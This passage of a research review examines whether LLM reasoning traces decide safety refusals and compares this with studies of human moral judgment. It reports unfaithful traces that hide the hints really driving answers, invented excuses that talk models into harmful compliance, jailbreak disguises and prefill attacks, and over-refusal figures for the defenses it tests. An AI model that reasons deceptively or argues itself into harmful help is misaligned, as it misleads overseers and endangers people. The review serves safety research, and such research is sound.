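Many traces seem to weigh both sides, moving from a request's possible danger to the good reason the user may have, then back to the danger. To test whether these shifts affect the final answer, Ri and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label each sentence of a trace as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Wherever the stance changed, they sampled 100 final answers from just before the change and 100 from just after it.

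Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a change of stance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of these changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed, so the doubt the model expressed no longer affected its decision.

The test would miss small effects. With 100 answers on each side, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would usually not be statistically significant, and several such rises could add up over a long trace. The changes that did pass the test moved the answer toward the new stance 87% to 98% of the time. The models therefore do sometimes deliberate in the way deliberative alignment is meant to teach, but not often.

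### Testing the defenses again

Ri and colleagues next ran nine published defenses on the same models. Three of them add text to the trace as the model generates it. PSR inserts a question every 32 tokens about whether the model's text is harmful, SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model's uncertainty about its next words suddenly drops, and SafePath opens the trace with a sentence about safety. The other six train the model, and they include STAR-1, whose traces come from another model, and ThinkSafe, whose traces come from the model itself. Two of the six have not yet appeared in this report. SafeKey gives extra weight to the sentence where a trace turns toward a safe answer, and R1-ACT uses short traces that assess the harm and refuse immediately.

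Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Defense | Qwen3 8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| PSR | 86.9% / 6.1% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 29.8% / 42.7% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 21.3% / 49.2% |
| SafePath | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
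| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

None of the defenses lowered both rates on any of these three models. Ri and colleagues conclude that the defenses mostly reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. That is a fair summary, but some of these tradeoffs are much better than others.

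One way to judge them is to imagine a defense with no judgment at all, which turns a random share $f$ of the model's answers into refusals. If the model starts with attack success rate $a$ and over-refusal rate $b$, it ends up with

$$a' = (1-f)\,a, \qquad b' = b + f\,(1-b)$$

This defense would need an $f$ of about 0.6 to bring Qwen3's attack success rate from 86.9% down to RAPO's 34.7%, and that would raise over-refusal to about 62%. RAPO raised it to only 35%, so it taught Qwen3 to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent. ThinkSafe also did clearly better than random refusal on Qwen3, but STAIR did slightly worse. On Phi-4, all three defenses that add text to the trace did worse than random refusal. SafePath raised over-refusal to 71.9%, compared with about 59% for random refusal at the same attack success rate. A reminder about safety seems to have made Phi-4 refuse more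 harmless requests in particular.

Training gpt-oss-20b on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of another model's reasoning, nearly tripled the success rate of attacks on it. The model had already learned to reason about OpenAI's policies, and the new training seems to have undone much of the benefit, although it also made the model far more willing to answer harmless prompts.

These over-refusal rates are much higher than those in the papers that introduced the defenses. In Lee and colleagues' own test, ThinkSafe barely raised Qwen3 8B's rate. Ri and colleagues chose harder harmless prompts and retrained every model, filtering ThinkSafe's data with a different classifier. Their classifiers also sort answers into refusals and compliances, so a cautious partial answer to a harmful request may count as a successful attack even if it gives no dangerous help. This would penalize models trained to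 give such answers, such as GPT-5.

The defenses did not make the traces more deliberative either. The three that add text usually reduced the number of stance changes, including those that affected the answer. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train on the model's own traces, had a similar effect on stance changes and left the outcome as predictable from the first token as before. Training on outside traces with STAR-1 or SafeKey made the outcome less predictable, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, and left the number of stance changes that affected the answer roughly the same.

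### What an early signal can and cannot prove

A probe can predict an outcome that later steps still have to produce. For example, it may detect features of a prompt that make a refusal likely, such as openly criminal wording, while the model still needs the reasoning trace to get from those features to a refusal. The probes were also wrong for at least 12% of prompts, even in the best case.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, found that being able to predict an outcome does not always mean being able to change it. They made one small change to a model's internal state early in its trace, then let the model continue freely. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, probes became better at predicting risk over the first five tokens. The same change had a strong effect from the second token to the sixth and a much weaker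 one after that. Making the change at the third token raised the share of fully safe traces and answers from 29% to 82% on a set of harmful requests. About 98% of this gain came from the different word the model wrote next. The first few words of a trace can therefore influence the rest of the trace and the answer.

How much a model needs its trace also depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, probes could read the final answer long before it appeared in the trace, and stopping the models early cut token use by up to 80% at similar accuracy. On hard, multi-step science questions, early stopping cut it by at most 30%. Backtracking and sudden insights appeared almost only in responses where the probes detected a large shift in the model's belief.

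A plainly harmful request is probably like a recall question, because the model can recognize it at once. A request written in cipher is more like a hard question. Until the model decodes the message, its internal state may reflect that the message is in cipher but can hardly reflect what it asks for. Ri and colleagues did not study jailbreak techniques directly. WildJailbreak covers many disguises of wording and framing, but the study did not separately test prompts that the model must first decode or translate. o1's published trace suggested that reasoning has the clearest benefit for such prompts.

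All four main models in the Princeton study also had at most 20 billion parameters. The results for Qwen3 32B and for Boppana and colleagues' larger models make it less likely that early signals appear only in small models. But they don't show whether thinking would still fail to improve both error rates in a frontier model with far more safety training.

### Whether traces report the real reasons

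A trace may influence the answer and still misstate why the model chose it. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, for example by mentioning that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

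The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omission. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings less than 2% of their traces revealed this. The traces often contained a made-up argument for the wrong answer instead.

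Anthropic also tried to make traces more faithful with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers on difficult math and coding problems. Faithfulness rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. The reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment also scores only the answer, so it may not do much to keep the rules a model cites consistent with its actual reasons.

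Anthropic points out that the questions in its tests were easy enough to answer without a reasoning trace. A model that needs its trace to solve a problem may be less able to hide what it relies on. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that the policy passages o1 quotes determined its answer. A model could decide to refuse because of one alarming word and then write a paragraph about the relevant rule.

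Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, observed something like this when models choose whether to use a tool. A probe could often predict the choice before the model wrote any reasoning. The researchers altered the internal signal for that choice, which reversed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the behavior reversed, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice instead of objecting to it.

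### When the trace does change the verdict

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, by Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, provides the strongest evidence that reasoning matters for refusals. They gave 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts to four open models, generated five reasoning traces for each prompt and sampled five answers from each trace. They scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If whether a model would refuse were settled before it began to reason, answers from the same trace would vary as much as answers from different traces for the same prompt.

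| Model | Average spread of scores, same prompt | Average spread of scores, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread is a standard deviation, which tends to be smaller among five answers than among 25 even when the trace has no effect. Part of the drop in the first three models may therefore come from the smaller sample. The smaller sample cannot explain the drop in gpt-oss-20b, where almost all the variation disappeared once the trace was fixed. But gpt-oss-20b varied little to begin with, because it gave the same verdict on most prompts whatever reasoning it wrote.

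The researchers then selected prompts for which the choice of trace affected whether the model complied, and regenerated the rest of the trace and the answer from each sentence onward. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. For one request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the trace opened with the model treating the task as its own problem, and 0 when it opened by describing a person asking for help with identity theft. The same sentences had similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which had also learned from DeepSeek-R1.

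In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome on such prompts developed gradually over the reasoning trace. The researchers suggest that distilled models may produce text that resembles deliberation but does not decide the answer. gpt-oss-20b learned to reason through reinforcement learning and was trained with deliberative alignment, but it is also larger than the distilled models, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

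These results conflict less with the Princeton ones than they first appear to. Ri and colleagues averaged over all prompts, and on most prompts the models' verdicts barely vary. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied the minority of prompts on which the verdicts do vary. In the distilled models, a verdict that depends on the first sentence would also be settled 20% of the way through the trace. The gpt-oss-20b results are harder to reconcile, and they may be the best evidence that deliberative alignment produces some real deliberation on borderline requests.

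A refusing trace can also help a model keep refusing. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) pushed the internal state of the distilled Llama model away from refusal. This reversed 39% of its refusals when the original trace stayed in place and 70% when they removed it. Traces that the model wrote during the push led it to comply in 48% of cases even after the push had stopped. These results come from one model and 100 requests.

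The start of the reasoning trace seems to be a weak point in distilled models. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both groups had fairly similar refusal signals while processing a harmful request. At the first token of the output, the signal stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the distilled models. Most of the distilled models' traces began with a word such as "Okay", even those that ended in refusal. Forcing the trace to begin with "Safety" cut attack success on plainly harmful requests from 37% to 4% in the 8B Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the 7B Qwen model.

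The researchers then trained an artificial token for this position, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It worked well on plain requests but less well on WildJailbreak, where the Llama model's attack success rate fell from 51% to 23%. They suggest that a disguise takes effect earlier, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 5% to 12% in the Llama model and from 13% to 37% in the Qwen model.

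### How reasoning can lead to compliance

If reasoning can change a model's decision, it can also make that decision worse. Yong and Bach observed self-jailbreaking after training in mathematics or code, with models making up excuses for answering requests they had recognized as harmful.

It occurred in many kinds of model with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including DeepSeek's distilled models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Nvidia's Nemotron, and s1.1, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on 1,000 science and puzzle problems. The models had learned by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. Yong and Bach found none of s1.1's most frequent excuse phrases in its training data, so the model can't have learned its excuses directly from that data.

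Besides assuming good intentions, a model might excuse its answer by supposing that the question was hypothetical, that it was for a story or a class, that answering could do some good, or that the law might allow an exception. People use much the same arguments to persuade models to comply. The models' excuses also got other chat models to comply when Yong and Bach attached them to the harmful requests.

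To measure how excuses affect a model, the researchers derived two nearly independent directions in the internal activity of s1.1-7B's parent model. One tracks the model's tendency to comply, and the other tracks the perceived harm of the request. Across 102 traces, a sentence containing an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When the researchers regenerated that sentence until it contained no excuse, the scores changed by only −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. The text before the sentence was identical, so the excuse itself must have caused the shift.

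The training in mathematics had also made s1.1-7B more inclined to comply before it began to reason. At the end of a harmful prompt, its compliance score was strongly positive, while the score of the model it was trained from was strongly negative. That fits the Princeton finding that much of the outcome is predictable at the start. The excuse then makes refusal even less likely. When Yong and Bach artificially raised the model's perception of harm right after an excuse, it refused more often again, so perceived harm does affect the answer.

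Self-jailbreaking may help explain why thinking made three of Ri and colleagues' four models more compliant. But only some of the harmful answers that Yong and Bach studied followed an excuse, so the other failures need another explanation.

Yong and Bach took the 50 safety examples for their remedy from STAR-1, mixed them into the training data of s1.1-7B, and retrained the model from its parent. They did the same with a Llama 8B model. None of the 50 examples contained a disguised request, so most of the tests below are out-of-distribution. The figures are attack success rates.

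| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama 8B, reasoning version | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| Past tense | 88.6% | 16.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% |
| Opening of a harmful answer supplied | 92.1% | 14.6% | 93.8% | 14.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The protection partly carried over to unfamiliar disguises. Training on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered the Llama model's rate on WildJailbreak only a little further, to 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training has to include disguised requests as well as plain ones. The retrained s1.1-7B kept its skill in mathematics and science, but they did not test the remedy on harmless requests that look dangerous. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the full STAR-1 set, over-refusal rose from 6% to 45.5%.

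Even after this training, about 37% of s1.1-7B's safe responses had an excuse for complying somewhere in the trace. The model had become less inclined to comply overall, and it refused despite what it had written. Someone reading only those traces would have expected the model to comply in many of these cases.

### Rewarding a model for considering the harm

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to train a model whose safety reasoning has more influence on its answers. They first gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to four open models, including gpt-oss-20b. Most traces never approached harmful content, and Kim and Kumar call this kind of reasoning a "rubber stamp". When a trace did become harmful, the answer usually became more harmful too. A model solving a math problem might try a wrong approach and then correct itself, but these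 models seldom followed a dangerous line of thought and then turned back. For an obviously harmful request, though, a short trace that goes straight to a refusal may be enough.

Their method rewards the trace $z$ and the answer $y$ for opposite things. If $H$ is a classifier's harmfulness score between 0 and 1, the two rewards on a harmful prompt are

$$r_{\text{trace}} = \min\big(H(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - H(y)$$

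The trace gets a higher reward the more it explores how the request could do harm, up to a cap, and the answer gets a higher reward the safer it is. On harmless prompts, the model gets a reward for being helpful. Exploring a dangerous reading of a request is meant to help the model judge whether that reading is right, so that it needn't refuse everything that looks suspicious.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The traces became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less useful. Training stabilized only when they gave each part of the response its own reward. The resulting 1.5B model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among open models of its class and size, and it performed about as well as an earlier 7B model. It was also more robust when an attacker supplied the beginning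 of a harmful trace, because they had trained it to turn back from such reasoning.

The method leaves harmful material in the trace on purpose, so a developer would have to keep the trace hidden.

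## Slow and intuitive moral judgment in people

Ri and colleagues could often predict, before a model had done any reasoning, whether it would refuse. Psychologists have similarly argued for decades over whether people's moral reasoning produces their judgments or mostly defends judgments they have already made.

Much of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, invented cases in which someone can save several people by harming fewer. In the two best-known cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push someone off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing, although each act would kill one person to save five. Psychologists call a judgment utilitarian if it favors the act with the best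 overall outcome, and deontological if it puts rights or duties ahead of the outcome.

### Greene's dual-process theory

In 2001, the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed that two kinds of thinking compete in such cases, one fast, effortless and unconscious, and the other slow, effortful and conscious. According to the theory, the idea of pushing someone to their death triggers an immediate negative emotional reaction, which leads most people to say that the act is wrong. To reach the utilitarian answer, a person has to override this reaction and compare how many people would die either way, which takes time and effort. The idea of flipping a switch triggers a weaker reaction or none, so more people accept the sacrifice.

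Greene's team looked for the two processes in brain scans, and *Time and moral judgment* (Suter and Hertwig, 2011) summarizes the results. Personal dilemmas, such as Footbridge, produced more activity than impersonal ones in brain regions associated with emotion. Regions associated with cognitive control became more active before people gave a utilitarian answer to a personal dilemma.

These results fit the theory, but the control regions might respond to any answer that goes against a first impulse. Kahane and colleagues (2012) tested this by including cases in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one, such as whether to lie to spare someone harm. People found counterintuitive judgments harder, whether utilitarian or deontological, and both kinds came with more activity in a region where activity may reflect emotional conflict. Most of the differences in brain activity depended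 on whether a judgment was intuitive, and few depended on which moral principle it followed.

In 2008, Greene's team tried to interfere with slow thinking. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of the theory, describes how each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time while digits scrolled underneath. In one condition, participants also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This extra task, a form of cognitive load, slowed utilitarian answers but had no effect on the speed of deontological ones, as the theory predicts. However, it didn't make utilitarian answers less common, as it should have if people needed their full attention to override an emotional response.

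### Haidt and the search for reasons

In Greene's theory, reasoning can overrule a first reaction. Jonathan Haidt, another psychologist, argued in 2001 that it rarely does. In his view, people usually judge by intuition and then look for arguments to support the judgment, as a lawyer argues for a client. He thought private reflection rarely changes someone's intuitions, though other people's arguments can.

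Haidt's most famous example is a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Many people immediately say that the act was wrong. When asked why, they mention dangers that the story has ruled out, such as birth defects. When an interviewer points this out, many still judge the act wrong but end up saying only that it is disgusting. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and Stanley and colleagues (2019) list it among the most frequently cited evidence that intuition comes before reasons.

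People who struggle to defend their judgment of the story may still have reasons for it. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* reports that many readers don't believe the story's assurances that no harm will follow. Someone who thinks the siblings ran a serious risk has a reason to object, even if the interviewer won't accept it. A person may also have thought about incest years earlier and remember only the conclusion, so failing to state a reason on demand doesn't prove that reasoning never contributed to the judgment.

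Haidt compares moral reasoning to a lawyer defending a judgment that intuition has already made. Models did something similar when they wrote justifications for choices that researchers had altered by intervening in the models' internal processing. Self-jailbreaking models differ because they first judged the request harmful and then used excuses to abandon that judgment.

### Hurrying people and slowing them down

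If slow reasoning changes moral judgments, people should answer differently when they have less time for it. Suter and Hertwig ran the first experiments that controlled that time directly. They gave 67 psychology students ten dilemmas. Half of the students had to answer within eight seconds of seeing the question, and the other half had to wait three minutes before answering. In a second experiment, 80 students set their own pace after being told either to answer quickly and intuitively or to deliberate for as long as they liked.

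The table shows the share of deontological answers, that is, how often the students said that the sacrifice was wrong.

| Kind of dilemma | Eight-second limit | Three-minute wait | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, harm as a means to the goal | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Personal, harm as a side effect | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Impersonal | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

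Time made a statistically significant difference only in dilemmas where someone had to harm a person directly as a means of saving others, which is where Greene's theory predicts the strongest emotional reaction. But the result comes from three dilemmas and fairly few students, who spent almost half a minute reading each dilemma before the question appeared.

Another group of 34 students spent three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They gave deontological answers 31% of the time, the same as students who had three minutes to think. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought continued during the distraction. A simpler possibility is that the emotional reaction faded, in which case the passing of time mattered more than any reasoning.

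Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tried to make people more reflective without setting a time limit. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short math puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, people must work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Participants who took the test before reading moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers than those who took it afterward. Among those who took it first, those who solved more puzzles also gave more utilitarian answers.

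The second experiment returned to Julie and Mark and tested whether people respond to the quality of an argument. Some participants read a strong argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong: disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which contraception had ruled out, so disgust was a poor guide. Others read a weak argument, roughly that the act would add to the love in the world. When participants had to answer immediately, the two arguments had similar effects. After two minutes of thought, those who had read the strong argument judged the siblings less harshly. This was better evidence for reasoning than a general shift toward utilitarian answers, because it suggested that people used the extra time to tell good reasons from bad ones.

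### Replications and the average effect

Neither of Paxton, Ungar and Greene's main results has replicated well. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat the study. In one, people who saw the puzzles before the dilemmas did not give more utilitarian answers.

Herec and colleagues repeated the argument experiment with 347 Czech students and then with 717 more (*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, 2022). They had registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. In the first group, neither thinking time nor the strength of the argument made a difference. In the second, the strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for students who had two minutes to think.

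Time pressure also had little effect in a much larger test than Suter and Hertwig's. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög and colleagues (2016) found that 543 people who answered under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time, compared with 45.3% for 559 people who had to wait. The difference was not statistically significant, and it ran opposite to what Greene's theory predicts. A separate experiment with cognitive load found no significant effect either.

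Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies had tried to increase or reduce slow thinking by changing the time available, occupying people's attention, tiring or stressing them, or prompting them to reflect. To put different scales on a common footing, Rehren measured the gap between groups in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size:

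$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{more thinking}} - \bar{x}_{\text{less thinking}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average utilitarian score and $s$ is the spread of scores within the groups. A positive $g$ means that slow thinking made judgments more utilitarian. The combined estimate was 0.06, just short of statistical significance. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group that thought more would be more utilitarian than one from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if thinking had no effect.

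| Studies included, or correction applied | Combined effect $g$ |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 |
| Only personal dilemmas on which people disagree | 0.05 |
| Studies that confirmed their method had worked | 0.11 |
| Peer-reviewed studies | 0.08 |
| Other studies, such as dissertations | −0.05 |
| Corrected for missing studies, first method | −0.02 |
| Corrected for missing studies, second method | −0.11 |

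Small studies with results against the theory seem to be missing from the journals. When Rehren corrected for this, the average effect disappeared under one method and became negative under another, though the second method tends to overcorrect. Restricting the analysis to personal dilemmas, as Greene had recommended, didn't strengthen the evidence for the theory.

A defender of the theory could reply that these methods don't change how people think. Studies that checked whether participants had thought for longer, or had found the extra task demanding, did show a small but statistically significant effect of 0.11. But Rehren points out that if the methods don't work, the experiments can't support the theory either.

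Comparisons between individuals give Greene's theory more support. Across eight studies, Patil and colleagues (2021) found that people who reason more carefully also tend to give more utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas. These comparisons can't show that careful reasoning causes those answers, since careful reasoners may also differ from other people in education or in how strongly they react to imagined violence.

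Reflection can also lead people to give more weight to moral rules. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on experiments in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, such as a rule against killing, but did not change their sensitivity to consequences. People who reflect on a dilemma may find better arguments for a duty as easily as for the greater good.

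### Utilitarian answers given at once

Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested whether individual people change their minds about a moral dilemma when they have time to think. Comparing hurried people with unhurried ones can't show this, so each participant answered the same dilemma twice. Participants gave their first answer under a short deadline while remembering a complicated pattern of dots. They then saw the dilemma again and could think for as long as they liked before giving a final answer.

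According to Greene's original theory, most people whose final answer was utilitarian should have started with a deontological one. Let $n_{UU}$ be the number who gave the utilitarian answer both times, and $n_{DU}$ the number who switched to it after starting with the deontological one. The share of final utilitarian answers that needed no correction is

$$\frac{n_{UU}}{n_{UU}+n_{DU}}$$

Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 gave the utilitarian answer both times, 10 switched to it, 5 switched away from it and 25 gave the deontological answer both times. Of the 70 people who ended with the utilitarian answer, 60 (86%) had started with it. The total number giving that answer rose only from 65 to 70. Most people kept their first answer, which is one way that more time can have so little average effect.

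De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, writes that in the vast majority of cases in the four studies, people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given it in the first stage. The exceptions first gave a deontological answer and then corrected it.

Participants may have repeated their first answer partly to seem consistent, which would understate the effect of deliberation. That wouldn't explain why so many of them initially gave the utilitarian answer under pressure. They may have deliberated a little before the deadline. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, concedes that no experiment can fully rule this out, because the theory doesn't define how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. But shorter deadlines and harder memory tasks usually didn't change the results.

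People who give the deontological answer also seem to notice the utilitarian argument quickly. In their 2017 paper *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys tested whether such people sense the conflict without deliberating. Researchers usually test for this by comparing an ordinary dilemma with a version in which both principles agree, such as whether to kill five people to save one. De Neys reports that people tend to be slower and less confident on the ordinary dilemma, even when they choose the deontological answer under time pressure or cognitive load.

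Greene has since accepted that neither answer is reliably faster, but he still holds that the two depend on different brain systems. Some of the best evidence comes from patients with brain damage. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion, give far more utilitarian answers than healthy people do. In several studies, people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and imagination, have given more deontological answers. On this revised view, emotion and cost–benefit thinking both produce quick responses, and slower thought may help people decide between them.

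None of this shows that the utilitarian answer is right. De Neys warns against assuming that slow thinking is correct by definition and gives a counterexample from arithmetic. To decide whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder, some people worked through each step, while others relied on the fact that all the numbers were even. On problems where this shortcut gave the right answer, people who scored lower on tests of cognitive capacity did better, because higher scorers more often used the long method and made mistakes.

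### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's, even though philosophers ought to be better at applying principles consistently.

A follow-up study gave expertise and reflection a better chance to help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. One case was always Switch, and the other was either Push, a version of Footbridge, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the trolley's path.

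The researchers asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and imagining other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49.

People who had just condemned pushing or dropping someone tended to judge Switch more harshly, so people were more likely to give both cases the same rating when Switch came second.

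| Participants | Same rating for both cases, Switch first | Same rating for both cases, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The effect looks larger among ethics specialists than among other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem were no less affected. The instructions to reflect lowered the share of people who rated the two cases the same from 54% to 39%, but didn't detectably reduce the influence of order.

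The participants also saw a problem in which only the wording changed. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 for certain, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Another version describes the same programs by how many people will die, so under Program A, 600 die. Some participants saw a similar problem about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers who saw the "die" wording first, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those who saw the "saved" wording first. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%.

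Framing effects are the closest the dilemma research comes to a disguised request, because the wording changes while the facts and the right answer stay the same. Reflection didn't measurably help here either, although the instructions told people to think about other ways of describing the case and many of the philosophers knew about such effects. The choices would be reasonable if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", but Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because answers moved closer to an even split on the second problem, where the same reading should have produced the same pattern.

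Even the principles that philosophers endorsed could depend on the cases they had just read. In the 2012 study, 62% of them supported the doctrine of double effect after reading the cases in one order, and 46% after reading them in the other. The doctrine says that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The follow-up didn't reproduce this result, but it found that 32% of philosophers who had seen Drop said that harming someone face to face is better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. People may therefore adjust a rule to fit a judgment they have just made, as Haidt would expect.

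Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that judgments so easily swayed may be too unstable to build philosophical theories on. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers. But the experiments tested judgments made after a minute or two of reflection on an online questionnaire, so they are weaker evidence about the judgments a philosopher reaches after working on a problem for months and answering critics.

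### Noticing that a rule applies

Moral dilemmas differ from disguised requests because they state the harm openly. Readers of Footbridge know that the push will kill someone, so the experiment tests which of two principles they follow. When someone hides a request for malware in a story, the policy already settles how to treat malware, but the model has to notice that the story asks for it. The weak effects of time on dilemmas therefore provide little evidence about whether longer thinking helps a model uncover a known kind of harm. They are more relevant when a model has recognized the danger and still has to choose between safety and an instruction to help.

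People can't deliberate about a harm unless something prompts them to. The usual explanation is that they start thinking slowly when slow thinking disagrees with their intuition. De Neys points out that this is circular, because a person would already have to be thinking slowly to detect the disagreement. De Neys proposes that people start to deliberate when two intuitions of similar strength conflict. A good disguise could prevent this by making the harmless reading feel so obvious that no second intuition competes with it.

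Psychologists have tested noticing more directly in research on analogy. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied a puzzle in which a doctor must use rays to destroy a patient's stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. About one person in ten thinks of this without help.

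Before trying the puzzle, participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Every road to it has mines that a large force would set off, so the general divides the army into small groups and sends them along different roads to arrive together. The solution to the medical puzzle has the same structure. In one experiment, about 20% of participants found the solution when nobody mentioned a connection between the story and the puzzle. When the researchers said that the story might help, about 90% found it.

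The participants had understood the story and could apply it, but most of them hadn't thought to look back at it. A hint about invented roles similarly helped Wang, Qin and colleagues' reasoning models without retraining. In both cases, though, the hint came from someone who already knew what to look for, and an attacker won't provide one.

Surface details affect which earlier examples come to mind. In 1987, Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh gave people a story about repairing a light bulb's filament with either lasers or ultrasound. People were more likely to connect the story with the tumor puzzle on their own when it involved lasers, which resemble the doctor's rays. Once the researchers told them to use the story, this detail mattered much less. A disguise exploits the same weakness by removing the surface features that would remind a reader of the plain request.

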